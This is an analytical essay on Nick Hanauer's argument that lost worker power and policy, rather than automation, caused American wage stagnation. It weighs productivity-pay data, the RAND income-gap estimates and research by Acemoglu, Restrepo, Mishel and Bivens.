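# Nick Hanauer's claim that policy and power, not technology, drive wage stagnation

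## What Hanauer claims and how he argues for it

Nick Hanauer is a Seattle entrepreneur and venture capitalist who argues that American pay fell behind economic growth because workers lost power, not because of technology. He was the first investor in Amazon outside the founder's family and sold one of his own companies to Microsoft for more than $6 billion, according to a May 2026 interview in Washington Monthly. He also founded Civic Ventures, a public policy group, and hosts the podcast Pitchfork Economics, where he presses for higher wage floors and stronger protection for workers.

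Some economic terms recur in his argument. Productivity is output per hour of work. A real wage is hourly pay adjusted for rising prices, so if pay and prices both rise by 5%, the real wage stays the same. The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, while the rest goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders. Bargaining power is workers' ability to get a larger part of what their work produces, through unions, legal minimum wages or the option of another job.

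Economists use the term wage stagnation for slow growth in typical workers' real pay while productivity keeps rising. One cause is a fall in the labor share, the fraction of the value produced that goes to workers. If an hour of work adds $50 of value and the worker receives $30, the labor share is 60%. If a better machine then raises the value to $100 while pay and prices stay the same, productivity doubles, the real wage is flat and the labor share falls to 30%. Typical workers can also fall behind when executives and specialists take more of the money that goes to labor, even if the labor share doesn't change. Hanauer complains of both, often together.

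### Three claims in one story

Hanauer makes three claims that can be judged separately: typical pay fell behind productivity from the 1970s; workers' loss of power and deliberate policy caused this; and technology does not by itself determine who gains.

Hanauer and Eric Beinhocker, an Oxford professor who spent 18 years at the consulting firm McKinsey, write in their May 2026 essay *Market Humanism* that pay and productivity diverged in the mid-1970s and never came back together. Hanauer's favorite measure of the loss comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. He said in a 2026 Current Affairs interview, *Neoliberal Economics Was a Con From The Start*, that the median full-time worker would earn about $120,000 a year instead of about $60,000 if that worker had kept the same share of the economy since 1975.

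Hanauer and Beinhocker argue that many employers can pay less than a competitive market would require, because their workers have few alternatives. Economists call this monopsony, or employer wage-setting power. In the standard theory of a competitive labor market, by contrast, an employer pays a worker roughly what one more worker of that kind adds to the firm's revenue. Slow pay growth would then be a sign that the worker's contribution had grown slowly. "Wages, in short, reflect power," Hanauer and Beinhocker write, and they cite a 2026 study from the National Bureau of Economic Research that attributes about one-third of the slowdown in wage growth to monopsony. They would assign much of the rest to policy.

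Weaker unions are high on their list, since workers who bargain alone have little leverage over employers. The list also includes the federal minimum wage, which has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. Hanauer said on Pitchfork Economics in 2026 that it would be around $25 if it had risen with productivity. That is a more demanding standard than keeping up with prices, because it gives minimum-wage workers a full share of economic growth.

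He gives unusual weight to overtime rules. American law gives salaried employees below a pay threshold time and a half for work beyond 40 hours a week. Hanauer told Washington Monthly that the threshold used to cover about 65% of salaried workers and now covers perhaps 10 or 12%, and that employers have responded by turning three 40-hour jobs into two 60-hour jobs. Three people working 40 hours cost an employer 120 hours of pay. Two people working 60 hours cost 140 if the employer owes each of them time and a half for the last 20 hours, but only 80 if both draw a fixed salary set for a 40-hour week. Hanauer expects a higher threshold to create millions of jobs. It might create fewer, because employers could offer lower base salaries and let overtime pay make up the difference.

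The last item is shareholder-first management, the doctrine that a company exists to enrich its owners. Beinhocker told Current Affairs that his work at McKinsey amounted to holding wages down, raising productivity and passing the difference to shareholders. His account is good evidence of what some managers were trying to do, but it doesn't show how much of the national pay gap they caused.

Hanauer is enthusiastic about technology. In *How Robotics Will Affect the Availability of Employment and Social Benefits* (2015), the transcript of a Brookings panel discussion in Washington, he calls innovation the source of all prosperity and uses digging as an example. People once dug with their fingernails, then with sticks, shovels and machines. He says each new tool put the previous diggers out of business, yet far more people dig holes for a living now. In a 2019 episode of Pitchfork Economics,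 he applied the same view to pay, saying that social norms determine how employers use a technology and who benefits from it. This is a claim about what is possible. Even if it is true of every machine, a particular wave of machines might still have put workers at a disadvantage after the 1970s because nobody acted to prevent it.

### Middle-out growth

Hanauer's main argument for higher pay is that it makes the economy grow, rather than that it is fair. He calls this view middle-out economics and contrasts it with what he calls trickle-down economics, the belief that tax cuts and light regulation for owners of capital eventually benefit everyone. He and Beinhocker call the broader set of ideas behind his view market humanism, which draws on behavioral science, anthropology and the study of complex systems. They define prosperity as the accumulation of solutions to human problems and judge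 an economy by how well people live.

At Brookings, Hanauer described growth as a feedback loop between innovation and demand. When workers have more money, they buy more, and businesses hire to meet the extra demand. A larger market also gives people more reason to invent things worth buying, and as more people gain money and education, more are able to invent. In 2019 he added that when labor is cheap, firms have less reason to invest in saving it, and productivity suffers. By that reasoning, higher wages should bring more automation. Hanauer is comfortable with this because he expects demand to create new jobs, but his program then depends heavily on those jobs appearing.

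The demand link is plausible where businesses have idle staff and equipment. Where they are already at capacity, extra spending pushes up prices more than output. A transfer from owners to workers also raises total spending only if workers spend more of each dollar than owners do. This is likely when the owners are very rich, but less obvious when they are pension savers with a few shares.

Hanauer argues that the old policies were bad for growth. He told The New Republic in 2026 that annual growth fell from 4–4.5% to 2% as soon as supporters of those policies took over. His own essay with Beinhocker shows a smaller decline, from 3.8% a year in 1947–1970 to 3.3% in the 1970s and 2.6% from the 1980s onward. Growth in total output also depends on how fast the number of workers rises, which has little to do with wage policy, so the slowdown is weak evidence for either side.

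### From 2015 to *Markets Built for Humans*

Hanauer has been making this case for well over a decade. *Publications*, the list of articles on his website, includes attacks on stock buybacks and calls for a $15 minimum wage from 2015, a 2016 article on overtime with former labor secretary Robert Reich, and a 2021 piece with economist Larry Mishel whose title replaces wage "stagnation" with wage "suppression". Much of the argument is in that change of word, because "suppression" implies that somebody caused the trend, while "stagnation" only describes it. At Brookings in 2015, Hanauer had already called the loss of worker power deliberate and said it had benefited people like him enormously.

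*Markets Built for Humans* (Beinhocker and Hanauer, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Beinhocker and Hanauer launched the booklet at Oxford on March 5, 2026, according to INET Oxford (2026), the research institute that Beinhocker directs. It addresses policymakers, political strategists, business leaders and journalists, and draws on a longer book that they have yet to finish. Their position on wages has not changed since 2015. *Market Humanism* (International Environment Forum, 2026), a summary of the launch lecture, reports their view that large middle classes result from policies such as access to education and housing, fair taxation and support for workers, and that wages stagnated as such policies were dismantled. Their remedies include living wages, collective bargaining and rules that make it easier to change jobs.

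The booklet also compares a market economy to the board game Monopoly. Players start with equal money, but one ends up owning nearly everything because the gains from lucky rolls compound. The comparison is a fair warning that equal opportunity does not guarantee a broad middle class. However, it does not help explain what changed in the 1970s, since luck and compounding were also present in the 1950s. The booklet has to rely on policy to explain that change.

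They say less about technology. The launch statement mentions artificial intelligence once, beside climate change, as a problem that societies cannot address properly without better economic ideas. In 2026 Pitchfork Economics returned to the subject by replaying an older conversation with the labor economist David Autor. When Current Affairs interviewed Hanauer and Beinhocker about the booklet, it was Beinhocker who addressed technology as a rival explanation. He accepted that technology and foreign trade had powerful effects on the economy. But he said those effects do not really start until the 1990s, whereas the income trends began in the mid-1970s and early 1980s, so something else must have been responsible.

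Beinhocker's test of timing is sensible, but it also raises a problem for his own explanation. The essay's list of presidents who adopted the new policies begins with Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977, and Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981. Beinhocker told Washington Monthly that the focus on shareholder value got going in the late 1970s and 1980s. If pay stopped keeping up with productivity in the mid-1970s, or in the early seventies as Hanauer put it in 2019, most of the policies came afterward. They could have widened and prolonged the gap, but they could hardly have started it.

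### The barista and the auto worker

Hanauer's best-known illustration also comes from the Brookings panel. When the moderator, Darrell West, asked what could be done for low-skilled workers, Hanauer replied that the country has a problem with low-wage jobs rather than low-skilled ones. He said a Starbucks barista is as well trained as an auto worker of the 1950s or 1960s who earned a good middle-class income. He also said Starbucks is as profitable as General Motors was and creates as much value. He concluded that power is the only difference between the barista and a GM worker of 1965.

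Hanauer's point about training is a useful correction to the habit of judging workers' skill by their pay. But his step from company profits to power fails, because an individual worker can't bargain over a company's total profit. If two companies each make $1 billion a year, one with 50,000 employees could raise everyone's pay by $20,000 before its profit ran out, while one with 400,000 could raise it by only $2,500. West gave a real example of how far a company's value and headcount can diverge when he noted at the same event that Google, then worth $370 billion, had 55,000 employees, less than a tenth of what AT&T had at its height.

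The relevant comparison is value added per hour of work, meaning a company's sales minus what it buys from suppliers, divided by the hours its staff worked. Hanauer gave no such figure for either company. The figures would probably differ, because a car plant uses much more machinery per worker than a coffee shop does, and GM in 1965 faced few serious rivals, which left a large surplus for its powerful union to bargain over. A better test would compare workers in the same trade, such as café workers or auto workers, in 1965 and today.

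### A machine that replaces a tenth of the workforce

The other illustration comes from the 2019 episode of Pitchfork Economics with the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In it, a company uses a technology to replace 10% of its workforce. The owners could keep all the savings, or the remaining workers could each get a 10% raise. The published transcript seems to swap some lines between Hanauer and his co-host Paul Constant, mainly near the beginning and the end, but it attributes this passage to Hanauer, and the reasoning matches what he says elsewhere.

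With 100 workers at $50,000 each, the sums look like this before the cost of the machine:

| | Before the machine | Owners keep the saving | Remaining workers receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers employed | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Pay per worker | $50,000 | $50,000 | about $55,600 |
| Total payroll | $5.0 million | $4.5 million | $5.0 million |

The $500,000 saving would give each of the ninety remaining workers about $5,600, a raise of roughly 11%. If the machine cost $200,000 a year to own and run, $300,000 would be left and the raise would shrink to less than 7%. However large the raise, the ten displaced workers would lose their $50,000 wages until they found other jobs.

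Hanauer then says that workers with 10% more pay buy 10% more, so businesses must produce 10% more and hire. The table does not support this, because total payroll is no higher than before. The raises for the ninety only replace the wages of the ten. Spending is higher than it would be if the owners kept the money and left it idle, and it rises later, once the displaced workers have found new jobs. His two outcomes also leave out the possibility that the company could pass the saving to its customers through lower prices.

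The example does show that the same machine is compatible with very different divisions of the gain. An employer facing a strong union might well choose the last column, and the barista's employer might be able to pay more than it does. But neither case explains why the division changed across a whole economy over several decades. Weaker unions would have moved companies toward the middle column, but so would machines that made the remaining ninety easier to replace. Acemoglu replied on the spot that the decline of organized labor explains only a small part of what happened.

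## What statistics on pay, productivity and income show

The standard evidence that American pay fell behind productivity is a chart comparing output per hour with the hourly pay of ordinary workers. The best-known version is *The Productivity–Pay Gap*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a union-backed think tank. It sets both measures to 100 in the first quarter of 1948, and the July 2026 update extends them to the first quarter of 2026.

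The pay line covers production and nonsupervisory workers, about 80% of the private-sector workforce, and leaves out executives and other highly paid managers. It includes benefits as well as wages. The productivity line covers the whole economy, including government, and subtracts depreciation, the cost of buildings and equipment wearing out. According to the institute's data page, *Productivity and pay indexes* (2025), both lines use the chained consumer price index, which accounts for shoppers switching to cheaper goods when prices change.

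The quarterly figures give these changes:

| Period | Productivity | Typical hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1948 to early 1973 | +115% | +94% |
| Early 1973 to late 1979 | +1% | −2% |
| Late 1979 to early 2026 | +93% | +34% |

If pay had kept up with productivity since late 1979, it would now be about 45% higher. The gap opened mainly after 1979, later than Hanauer usually says. Pay stopped rising in the mid-1970s, but so did productivity by this measure. The later timing fits his list of policies better than his own dates do.

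Real pay did not regain its late-1978 level until the end of 1998, so "stagnation" describes those twenty years well. Since then, pay has risen by 30%, while productivity has risen by 55%.

### Three parts of the gap

Typical pay can fall behind productivity in three ways. Labor's share of income can fall. The well paid can get bigger raises than other workers, which shows up in the statistics as the mean (total pay divided by total hours) growing faster than the median (the pay of the worker in the middle). The prices of what people buy can also rise faster than the prices of what the economy produces, which includes things households never buy, such as factory machines. An hour's output then buys fewer groceries, even if nobody has taken a bigger share of it.

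Here is an invented economy in which all three happen:

| Invented figures, per hour of work | Early year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, adjusted by output prices | $50.00 | $100.00 | 100% |
| Output, adjusted by consumer prices | $50.00 | $90.00 | 80% |
| Mean pay | $37.50 | $60.00 | 60% |
| Median pay | $30.00 | $40.00 | 33% |

If pay had doubled along with output, the median worker would earn $60, which is $20 more than they do. In the order the table lists them, the price difference accounts for $6 of that gap, the fall in the labor share from 75% to two-thirds accounts for another $6, and unequal raises account for the last $8.

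The Economic Policy Institute's *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap* does the same calculation for the United States from 1979 to 2019. Productivity grew by 1.36% a year and median pay by 0.38%. Unequal pay accounts for 62% of the difference, the labor share for 19% and prices for 19%. The labor share's contribution rose from 13% of the gap in 1979 to 1995 to nearly half in 2000 to 2019.

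Workers as a group lost nothing to owners between 1979 and 2000. Mean pay rose 26.8% and productivity 26.4%, both adjusted using consumer prices. The pay that middle earners missed out on went to other employees. Larry Mishel, a former president of the institute, said on Pitchfork Economics that between 1979 and 2017 annual wages rose by 343% for the top 0.1% of earners and 22% for the bottom 90%. Some of those top earners were executives whose pay depended on the share price, so the distinction between labor and capital is less clear at the top. Even so, Hanauer's account of owners taking the gains fits the years after 2000 better than the two decades before.

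### The $50 trillion estimate

Hanauer's largest numbers come from *Trends in Income From 1975 to 2018* (Price and Edwards, 2020), which calculates what Americans would have earned if incomes at every level had grown as fast as the economy. Carter Price is a mathematician at RAND, and Kathryn Edwards was an economist there. They took incomes from the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households, and used tax-based data to fill in the highest incomes, which are partly hidden in the survey to protect privacy. They counted wages, business income, interest, rent and dividends, all before tax, and left out government transfers such as Social Security.

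Price and Edwards calculate what each 1975 income would have become by 2018 if it had grown by 118%, as real gross domestic product (GDP) per person did. In 2018 dollars, the median full-time worker aged 25 to 54 earned $42,000 in 1975 and $50,000 in 2018. Growth of 118% would have made that $92,000. Price and Edwards also express the actual gain as a percentage of the gain needed to match GDP growth. That is 16% for this worker ($8,000 out of $50,000) and 166% for someone at the threshold of the top 1%.

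The share of taxable income going to the bottom 90% fell from 67% in 1975 to 50% in 2018. Price and Edwards calculate that if the share had not changed, this group would have received $2.5 trillion more in 2018 and $47 trillion more over the whole period. Hanauer and David Rolf, a Seattle union leader, publicized the work in TIME. Civic Ventures' *The New Cost of American Inequality* (2025) quotes their article's reasoning that, at $2.5 trillion a year, the total would have passed $50 trillion by early 2020.

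The Fair Work Center, a Seattle group of which Rolf was president, funded the study, and Crooks and Liars (2020) carried a report that he and Hanauer had come up with the idea. On a later episode of Pitchfork Economics, Hanauer's co-host said that Hanauer's money had helped pay for the study. The data are public and the method is clear, so the funding is no reason to doubt the arithmetic, but the study's choice of benchmark is more questionable.

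GDP per person rises when an hour of work produces more, but also when more people work. Price and Edwards count 61 million full-time workers in 1975 and 124 million in 2018, while the population grew by only about half. If every full-time worker's income had risen by 118%, their combined income would have more than quadrupled while the economy little more than tripled, so the shortfall from 118% growth can't be what each of them lost. The Economic Policy Institute's productivity measure rose by about 72% over those years. The same increase in pay would have brought the median full-time worker to roughly $72,000, well below the $92,000 implied by 118% growth but well above the actual $50,000. Price and Edwards also acknowledge that GDP includes depreciation and employer health insurance, which taxable income leaves out.

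The same problem affects Hanauer's statements about families. In 2019 he told Daron Acemoglu on Pitchfork Economics that the median family would earn $105,000 or $110,000 a year, instead of $59,000, without 40 years of rising inequality. That increase, about 80%, is close to what Price and Edwards later found for the median full-time worker in the RAND study. On the episode with Mishel, he said the family would earn "like $100,000" if it had shared fully in productivity growth.

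By that standard the figure is too high. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that if median pay had kept up with productivity since 1979, it would have been $32.71 an hour in 2019 instead of $23.72, or 38% higher. The same increase would raise a family income of $59,000 to about $81,000. This conversion is rough because family income also depends on how many members work and for how long. A loss of around $22,000 a year is still serious, and it is easier to defend than a loss of $50,000. Hanauer's more recent claim that the median full-time worker's pay would double goes beyond even the RAND counterfactual.

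Price updated the estimate in February 2025. The abstract of *Measuring the Income Gap from 1975 to 2023*, posted on beSpacific, puts the shortfall at $3.9 trillion in 2023 and $79 trillion in total, and attributes the increase to inflation, rising inequality and the longer period. Five more years at $3.9 trillion would add less than $20 trillion, so at least $12 trillion of the increase must come from revaluing the earlier years. The total is almost half a century of income, much of which people would have spent or paid in tax, though a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Nearly $80 Trillion Redistributed from the Bottom 90% to the Top 1%*, calls it "wealth".

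### Average pay and price indexes

Some economists deny that pay has fallen significantly behind productivity. Martin Feldstein, who chaired Ronald Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that the gap largely disappears if one counts benefits as well as wages and adjusts pay for inflation with the same output prices used to measure productivity. Employers decide what a worker is worth by comparing the cost of an hour's work with the revenue from the product, and consumer prices don't enter into that comparison. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute has made a similar case for using average compensation. If the average tracks productivity, competition for workers seems to be raising pay as productivity grows, and the problem is how pay differs between workers.

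The institute's own figures support much of this. Average pay kept pace with productivity until 2000, and over the 40 years to 2019 it rose by 48% while productivity rose by 60%. But the average includes the executives and specialists whose raises are part of what Hanauer complains about. The institute replies that it compares productivity with median pay, and that the gap remains when both are adjusted for consumer prices, with productivity up 60% and median pay up 16%.

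The Heritage Foundation's *Workers' Compensation* rejects the claim that pay and productivity have diverged and traces it almost entirely to the institute, which compares pay from a payroll survey with net productivity. The choice of survey doesn't seem to matter much. From 1979 to 2019, pay rose by 14% in the institute's payroll-based series for nonsupervisory workers and by 16% in its median series, which comes from a household survey.

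Measured growth in real pay depends heavily on the price index used. Median weekly earnings were $482 in December 1999. Pew Research Center puts that at $928 in December 2025 dollars by the main consumer price index, but only $852 by the personal consumption expenditures index that Price and Edwards used. Real earnings rose about 12% over those 26 years by the consumer price index and about 22% by the expenditures index.

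The choice of price index matters much less for the gap between pay and productivity, provided the same index is used for both. The Economic Policy Institute used to adjust both with an older consumer index, and found that typical pay grew 14% and productivity 60% from 1979 to 2019. With the chained index it now uses, the figures are 24% and 69%. To keep up with productivity, pay in 2019 would have had to be 40% higher under the old index and 36% higher under the new one. The Census Bureau has also adopted the chained index for incomes from 2000 onward, and the American Enterprise Institute welcomed the change as more accurate, so the two sides have moved closer together on this point.

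Dean Baker, an economist who shares many of Hanauer's views, tried to separate the real losses from the statistical ones. He concluded that most of the divergence came from upward redistribution and some from measurement (Center for Economic and Policy Research, 2019). The institute's estimate, which attributes 81% to the two kinds of inequality and 19% to prices, is a reasonable guide to the proportions.

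### Taxes, transfers and households

Gerald Auten of the Treasury and David Splinter of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation dispute that the rich pulled far ahead. They argue that tax returns are a poor guide to long-run trends because tax reforms changed what business owners report and falling marriage rates split one household's income across two returns. Returns also miss a lot of income, including many employee benefits. After correcting for these problems and accounting for taxes and transfers, they find little change in the top 1%'s share of income since the 1960s.

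Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose own estimates show a steep rise, reply that the result depends on who is assumed to receive the income missing from tax returns. They argue that Auten and Splinter assign far too much of it to people below the top, particularly business income that owners hide from the tax authorities. The dispute has been hard to settle because nobody observes that income directly. It matters for the RAND totals because Price and Edwards took the top of their distribution from a database built on work by Piketty, Saez and Zucman. It matters little for the productivity–pay chart, which uses payroll data and excludes the highest earners.

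Taxes and transfers have little bearing on Hanauer's first claim, which is about pay. If an employer pays less and Medicaid, the public health program for low-income people, makes up the difference, the worker may live as well as before, but the pay has still fallen behind. Transfers do matter to his claims about living standards. Jeff Horwich (2023), in *Telling the nuanced story of economic inequality in the U.S.*, reports for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis that government redistribution slowed the rise in inequality over 50 years but didn't stop it. Median household earnings roughly doubled after inflation, though they fell further behind those of rich households.

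Household earnings can double even when pay is flat, because they rise when a second adult takes a job. Price and Edwards find this effect in their data. Among all adults with income, the median for white women doubled from $15,000 to $30,000, while for white men it rose only from $38,000 to $44,000. Shrinking households have the opposite effect and make income growth look smaller. The Cato Institute points out that households used to be larger, so past incomes look better than they were because the money had to support more people. The Congressional Budget Office corrects for this by dividing income by the square root of household size, so a family of four needs twice the income of a person living alone to count as equally well off. These complications are a good reason to judge Hanauer's claim on hourly pay rather than family income.

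### The labor share in 2026

The falling labor share has contributed more to wage stagnation since 2000. The Economic Policy Institute measures the share within corporations, where pay is easiest to separate from profit. Workers received 82.4% of corporate income in 2000, 77.9% in 2007 and 77.3% at the end of 2019. Unusually low unemployment raised the 2000 figure a little, but unemployment was just as low in 2019.

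A broader measure has since reached a record low. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, all the income earned from producing the country's output, in the third quarter of that year. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share is much lower than the corporate figure because gross domestic income also includes depreciation, rent, some taxes and the earnings of the self-employed. Far more Americans worked for themselves in 1929, on farms and in small shops, and their earnings did not count as employee pay. The employee share ought therefore to be higher today, which makes the current figure more striking. It does not show whether AI has contributed to the decline.

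The same difficulty applies to the whole gap. In the invented economy above, software might have taken over the bookkeeping and order-taking that middle-paid workers used to do. Those workers would then compete for other jobs and accept lower wages, while the specialists who run the software and the owners who paid for it would take more. Alternatively, the workers might have lost their union, and the company might have held down their pay and given the money to executives and shareholders. Either history could produce the same table. The Economic Policy Institute attributes the real gap to deliberate policy, but its three-part split shows only where the income went. Price told Hanauer in an interview that he had studied what happened and not why, and that it is very hard to assign 30% of the blame to one cause and 40% to another.

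## What studies of causes show about automation and worker power

Hanauer and Daron Acemoglu argued about what caused wage stagnation on a 2019 episode of Pitchfork Economics. Acemoglu said that for about four decades after the Second World War, machines took over many tasks in the American economy, but other technologies created new tasks for people at about the same pace, and the labor share held roughly steady in many industries. Around the 1980s, the labor share fell sharply in manufacturing, mining and a few other sectors. Automation continued, but new tasks no longer made up for it. Hanauer replied that this change had "a very simple explanation": working people had lost power.

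Acemoglu agreed that power and technology are intertwined, but he said weaker unions and a neglected minimum wage explain only a small part of what happened. If unions regained their 1970s strength and nothing else changed, he said, workers would be no better off, because evidence from Europe suggests that companies, if anything, automate faster where unions push harder for higher pay. He also wanted other changes, because government had stopped leading research as it did during the Cold War, technology companies preferred business models with few employees, and managers had come to serve only shareholders. Hanauer also names that last cause, so the two men disagree less than they seem to in the exchange.

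Hanauer also said that the median American family was the most prosperous in the world in 1965, and that families in Sweden, Denmark, Switzerland and Germany have since overtaken it. He said those countries have just as much technology but more powerful workers. He gave no income figures. Even if he is right, those countries could have caught up by adopting methods already used in America, regardless of what happened to American unions.

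Acemoglu answered that Italy and Greece also have powerful, militant unions, but these haven't helped workers much because employers automate to avoid dealing with them. German and Swedish unions protect workers while planning with companies for the long term. German manufacturers adopted robots quickly as their workforce aged, yet they also created many new manufacturing jobs. The comparison supports Hanauer's view that the same machines can affect workers very differently. It also suggests that strong unions are not enough to protect workers, but it isn't conclusive because it covers only four countries, which differ in many other ways.

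Acemoglu discussed Germany again on a later episode of Pitchfork Economics, about *Power and Progress*, his book with the economist Simon Johnson. He said that when BMW or Volkswagen installs robots, it retrains production workers for technical jobs. It does so because apprenticeships have given those workers skills that the company wants to keep, labor is scarce, and unions and works councils, which represent employees inside a company, press managers to find new work for them. American companies, he said, tend to install the same robots and let the workers go.

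He thinks the direction of technology is a choice, made partly through public policy. By his rough figures, American taxes add 25% or more to the cost of a worker and about 5% to the cost of a machine. At those rates, a worker paid $20 an hour costs the company $25, while a machine that costs $23 an hour before tax costs about $24. The company buys the machine even though the worker would be cheaper without the taxes. An economist could reasonably attribute that lost job to either technology or policy.

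### Measuring the effect of automation

The main estimate on Acemoglu's side comes from *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, which he wrote with the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo and published in *Econometrica* in 2022. They sort American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education and ethnic background, and compare how each group's wages changed from 1980 to 2016. For each of 49 industries, they estimate how much automation reduced the labor share. They divide that loss among the groups according to who did the industry's routine jobs, which follow set procedures and are easiest to automate. This gives each group's task displacement, the portion of its work lost to machines.

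Suppose automation takes over a fifth of the routine work in car making. A group that earned 40% of its wages from that work has a task displacement of 8%, while a group that earned 5% of its wages from it has a task displacement of 1%. If the first group's wages then fall behind the second's, and the same pattern holds across hundreds of groups, automation is a likely reason.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that task displacement accounts for 50 to 70% of the changes since 1980 in what groups of American workers earn relative to one another. Their estimate allows for workers who lose tasks competing for other people's jobs and holding down pay there. The hardest step is isolating the effect of automation, because an industry's labor share can also fall when its union collapses. Comparing groups also explains little about executives whose pay rises faster than that of other graduates of the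 same age and sex.

In their model, automation can do this without raising productivity much. If a machine does $30-an-hour work for $29, the worker loses the task but the company saves only a dollar an hour.

### Machines and well-paid jobs

*Automation and Rent Dissipation*, a later paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), includes worker power in its account of automation. Some jobs pay more than the same people could earn elsewhere, and economists call the extra pay a rent. It may come from union bargaining, licensing rules or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated. When a company considers automating a job, it compares the machine's cost with the wage it actually pays, including the rent.

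Say a worker earns $27 an hour but could produce and earn only $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $24. The company saves $3 an hour by automating and the worker loses $7. The economy as a whole is $4 an hour worse off, because the machine costs $24 and the worker it replaces produces only $20 elsewhere.

To test whether this happened, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured rents using pay differences between industries and occupations for similar workers, pay cuts after layoffs, and quit rates, since people seldom leave jobs that pay unusually well. Groups more exposed to automation moved out of high-rent jobs faster than other groups. The jobs they lost had paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives. Within those groups, the biggest wage losses came between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where workers with the best-paid jobs would be.

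They attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016 to automation. Lower demand for the displaced workers accounts for 42 percentage points and lost rents for the other 10. Lost rents are therefore about a fifth of automation's contribution. *Study* (Dizikes 2026), an MIT News article about the paper, mistakenly describes them as a fifth of all the growth in inequality. Automation cut costs enough to raise productivity by only 3% over the 36 years, and replacing workers in high-rent jobs wiped out 60–90% of that gain.

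Both explanations apply to the 10 points, because many of those workers owed their extra pay to bargaining power and lost it to automation. This is awkward for Hanauer, since a raise won in one industry gives employers more reason to automate its jobs. But employers with wage-setting power also have a reason to automate too much, and they hire too few people, because attracting one more worker means raising everyone's pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo also note an exception for efficient bargaining, in which workers and employers agree on the level of employment that is best for them jointly. This resembles the cooperation Acemoglu admires in Germany and Sweden.

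Hanauer's comments in the 2019 episode of Pitchfork Economics offer a good reply. He suggested that displaced factory workers could often find another job, but that it might pay $7.25 an hour without health insurance instead of $30 with it. Heidi Shierholz, then policy director at the Economic Policy Institute, agreed that the real problem was the lack of good jobs to move to. Better pay in the next job would reduce the harm even if machines displaced just as many people, and the task displacement estimates don't contradict this.

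### The objection about timing

Larry Mishel and Josh Bivens reject automation as an important cause of wage stagnation. In *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality* (2021), they argue that it has done nothing to hold down median wages since 1995. They had already argued in the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017) that a steady process like automation can't explain a sudden change in wage growth. Automation was rapid in the 1950s and 1960s, when pay rose across the board, and again in the late 1990s, which brought the best general wage growth in a generation.

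That report responded to an earlier study of industrial robots by Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose highest estimate was 670,000 jobs lost between 1990 and 2007, or about 40,000 a year. They estimated that trade with China had eliminated three times as many. They also found that other investment in information technology had a neutral or positive relationship with local employment, which weakens the case for blaming computers in general.

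The Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, an appendix to the 2021 report, gives growth rates for the equipment that automation requires:

| Period | Capital, growth per year | Computer hardware, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| 1973–1995 | 3.8% | 12.9% |
| 1995–2002 | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 2002–2007 | 2.9% | 8.0% |
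| 2007–2016 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Investment slowed after 2002 while pay kept falling behind, which supports the objection. But from 1973 to 1995, capital grew about as fast as during the postwar boom, hardware grew faster, and software grew by more than 16% a year. Typical pay stopped rising in those years, so automation remains a possible cause of the original break.

Mishel and Bivens argue that if machines had been raising demand for graduates after 2000, the pay advantage of a college degree should have kept growing. It grew by about 1% a year from 1979 to 2000 but by only about 0.1% a year from 2000 to 2019, while the gap between workers at the 95th percentile and the median widened faster than before. They also point out that about 60% of the rise in wage inequality is between people with the same level of education, and that skills don't explain the much larger raises at the very top.

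They aimed these arguments at older theories, in which computers favor graduates or squeeze out middle-wage occupations. Their report came out in May 2021, a month before the working paper on task displacement. Acemoglu's account of the missing new tasks is a reasonable answer to the point about the 1950s. Small productivity gains from automation would also explain why it barely shows up in the productivity figures. Neither idea explains how automation could have kept widening the gap after 2002 with so much less investment. The task displacement estimate treats 1980 to 2016 as a single period, so both sides could be right if most of the displacement came early.

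### Adding up the policy causes

Mishel and Bivens also built their own account of the gap between productivity and median pay, which they put at 43 percentage points for 1979 to 2017. They took estimates of how much each policy or business practice had reduced median pay, many of them from other economists, and added them up:

| Cause | Reduction in median pay | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment higher than necessary | 10.0% | 23% |
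| Decline of collective bargaining | 7.9% | 18% |
| Trade with low-wage countries | 5.6% | 13% |
| Pressure on suppliers from dominant buyers such as Walmart | 3.4% | 8% |
| Agreements not to work for a competitor | 2.25% | 5% |
| Contracting work out to lower-paying firms | 2.25% | 5% |
| Treating employees as independent contractors | 1.0% | 2% |
| Weaker overtime rules | 0.3% | 1% |
| Total | 32.7% | 76% |

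The table omits automation because its effect was set at zero for 1995–2017 and not estimated for 1979–1995. The 76% figure therefore does not come from comparing the effects of policy and technology, and automation could account for some of the remaining 24%.

The largest item depends heavily on which unemployment rate counts as full employment. Unemployment averaged 6.3% over the period. Mishel and Bivens treat 5.5% as full employment and estimate that median wages would have been 10% higher at that rate. They estimate that wages would have been 18.3% higher if unemployment had averaged 5%, which would raise the total to 41 of the 43 points. They acknowledge that the item for contracting out is a guess. It assumes that 15% of jobs moved to firms that pay 15% less.

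They count trade as policy because trade agreements protected companies and professionals while exposing other workers to competition. Acemoglu thinks offshoring works much like automation, since both take tasks away from the same workers, and Hanauer told him that outsourcing was "effectively the same thing." Not counting trade as policy would reduce the total from 76% to 63%.

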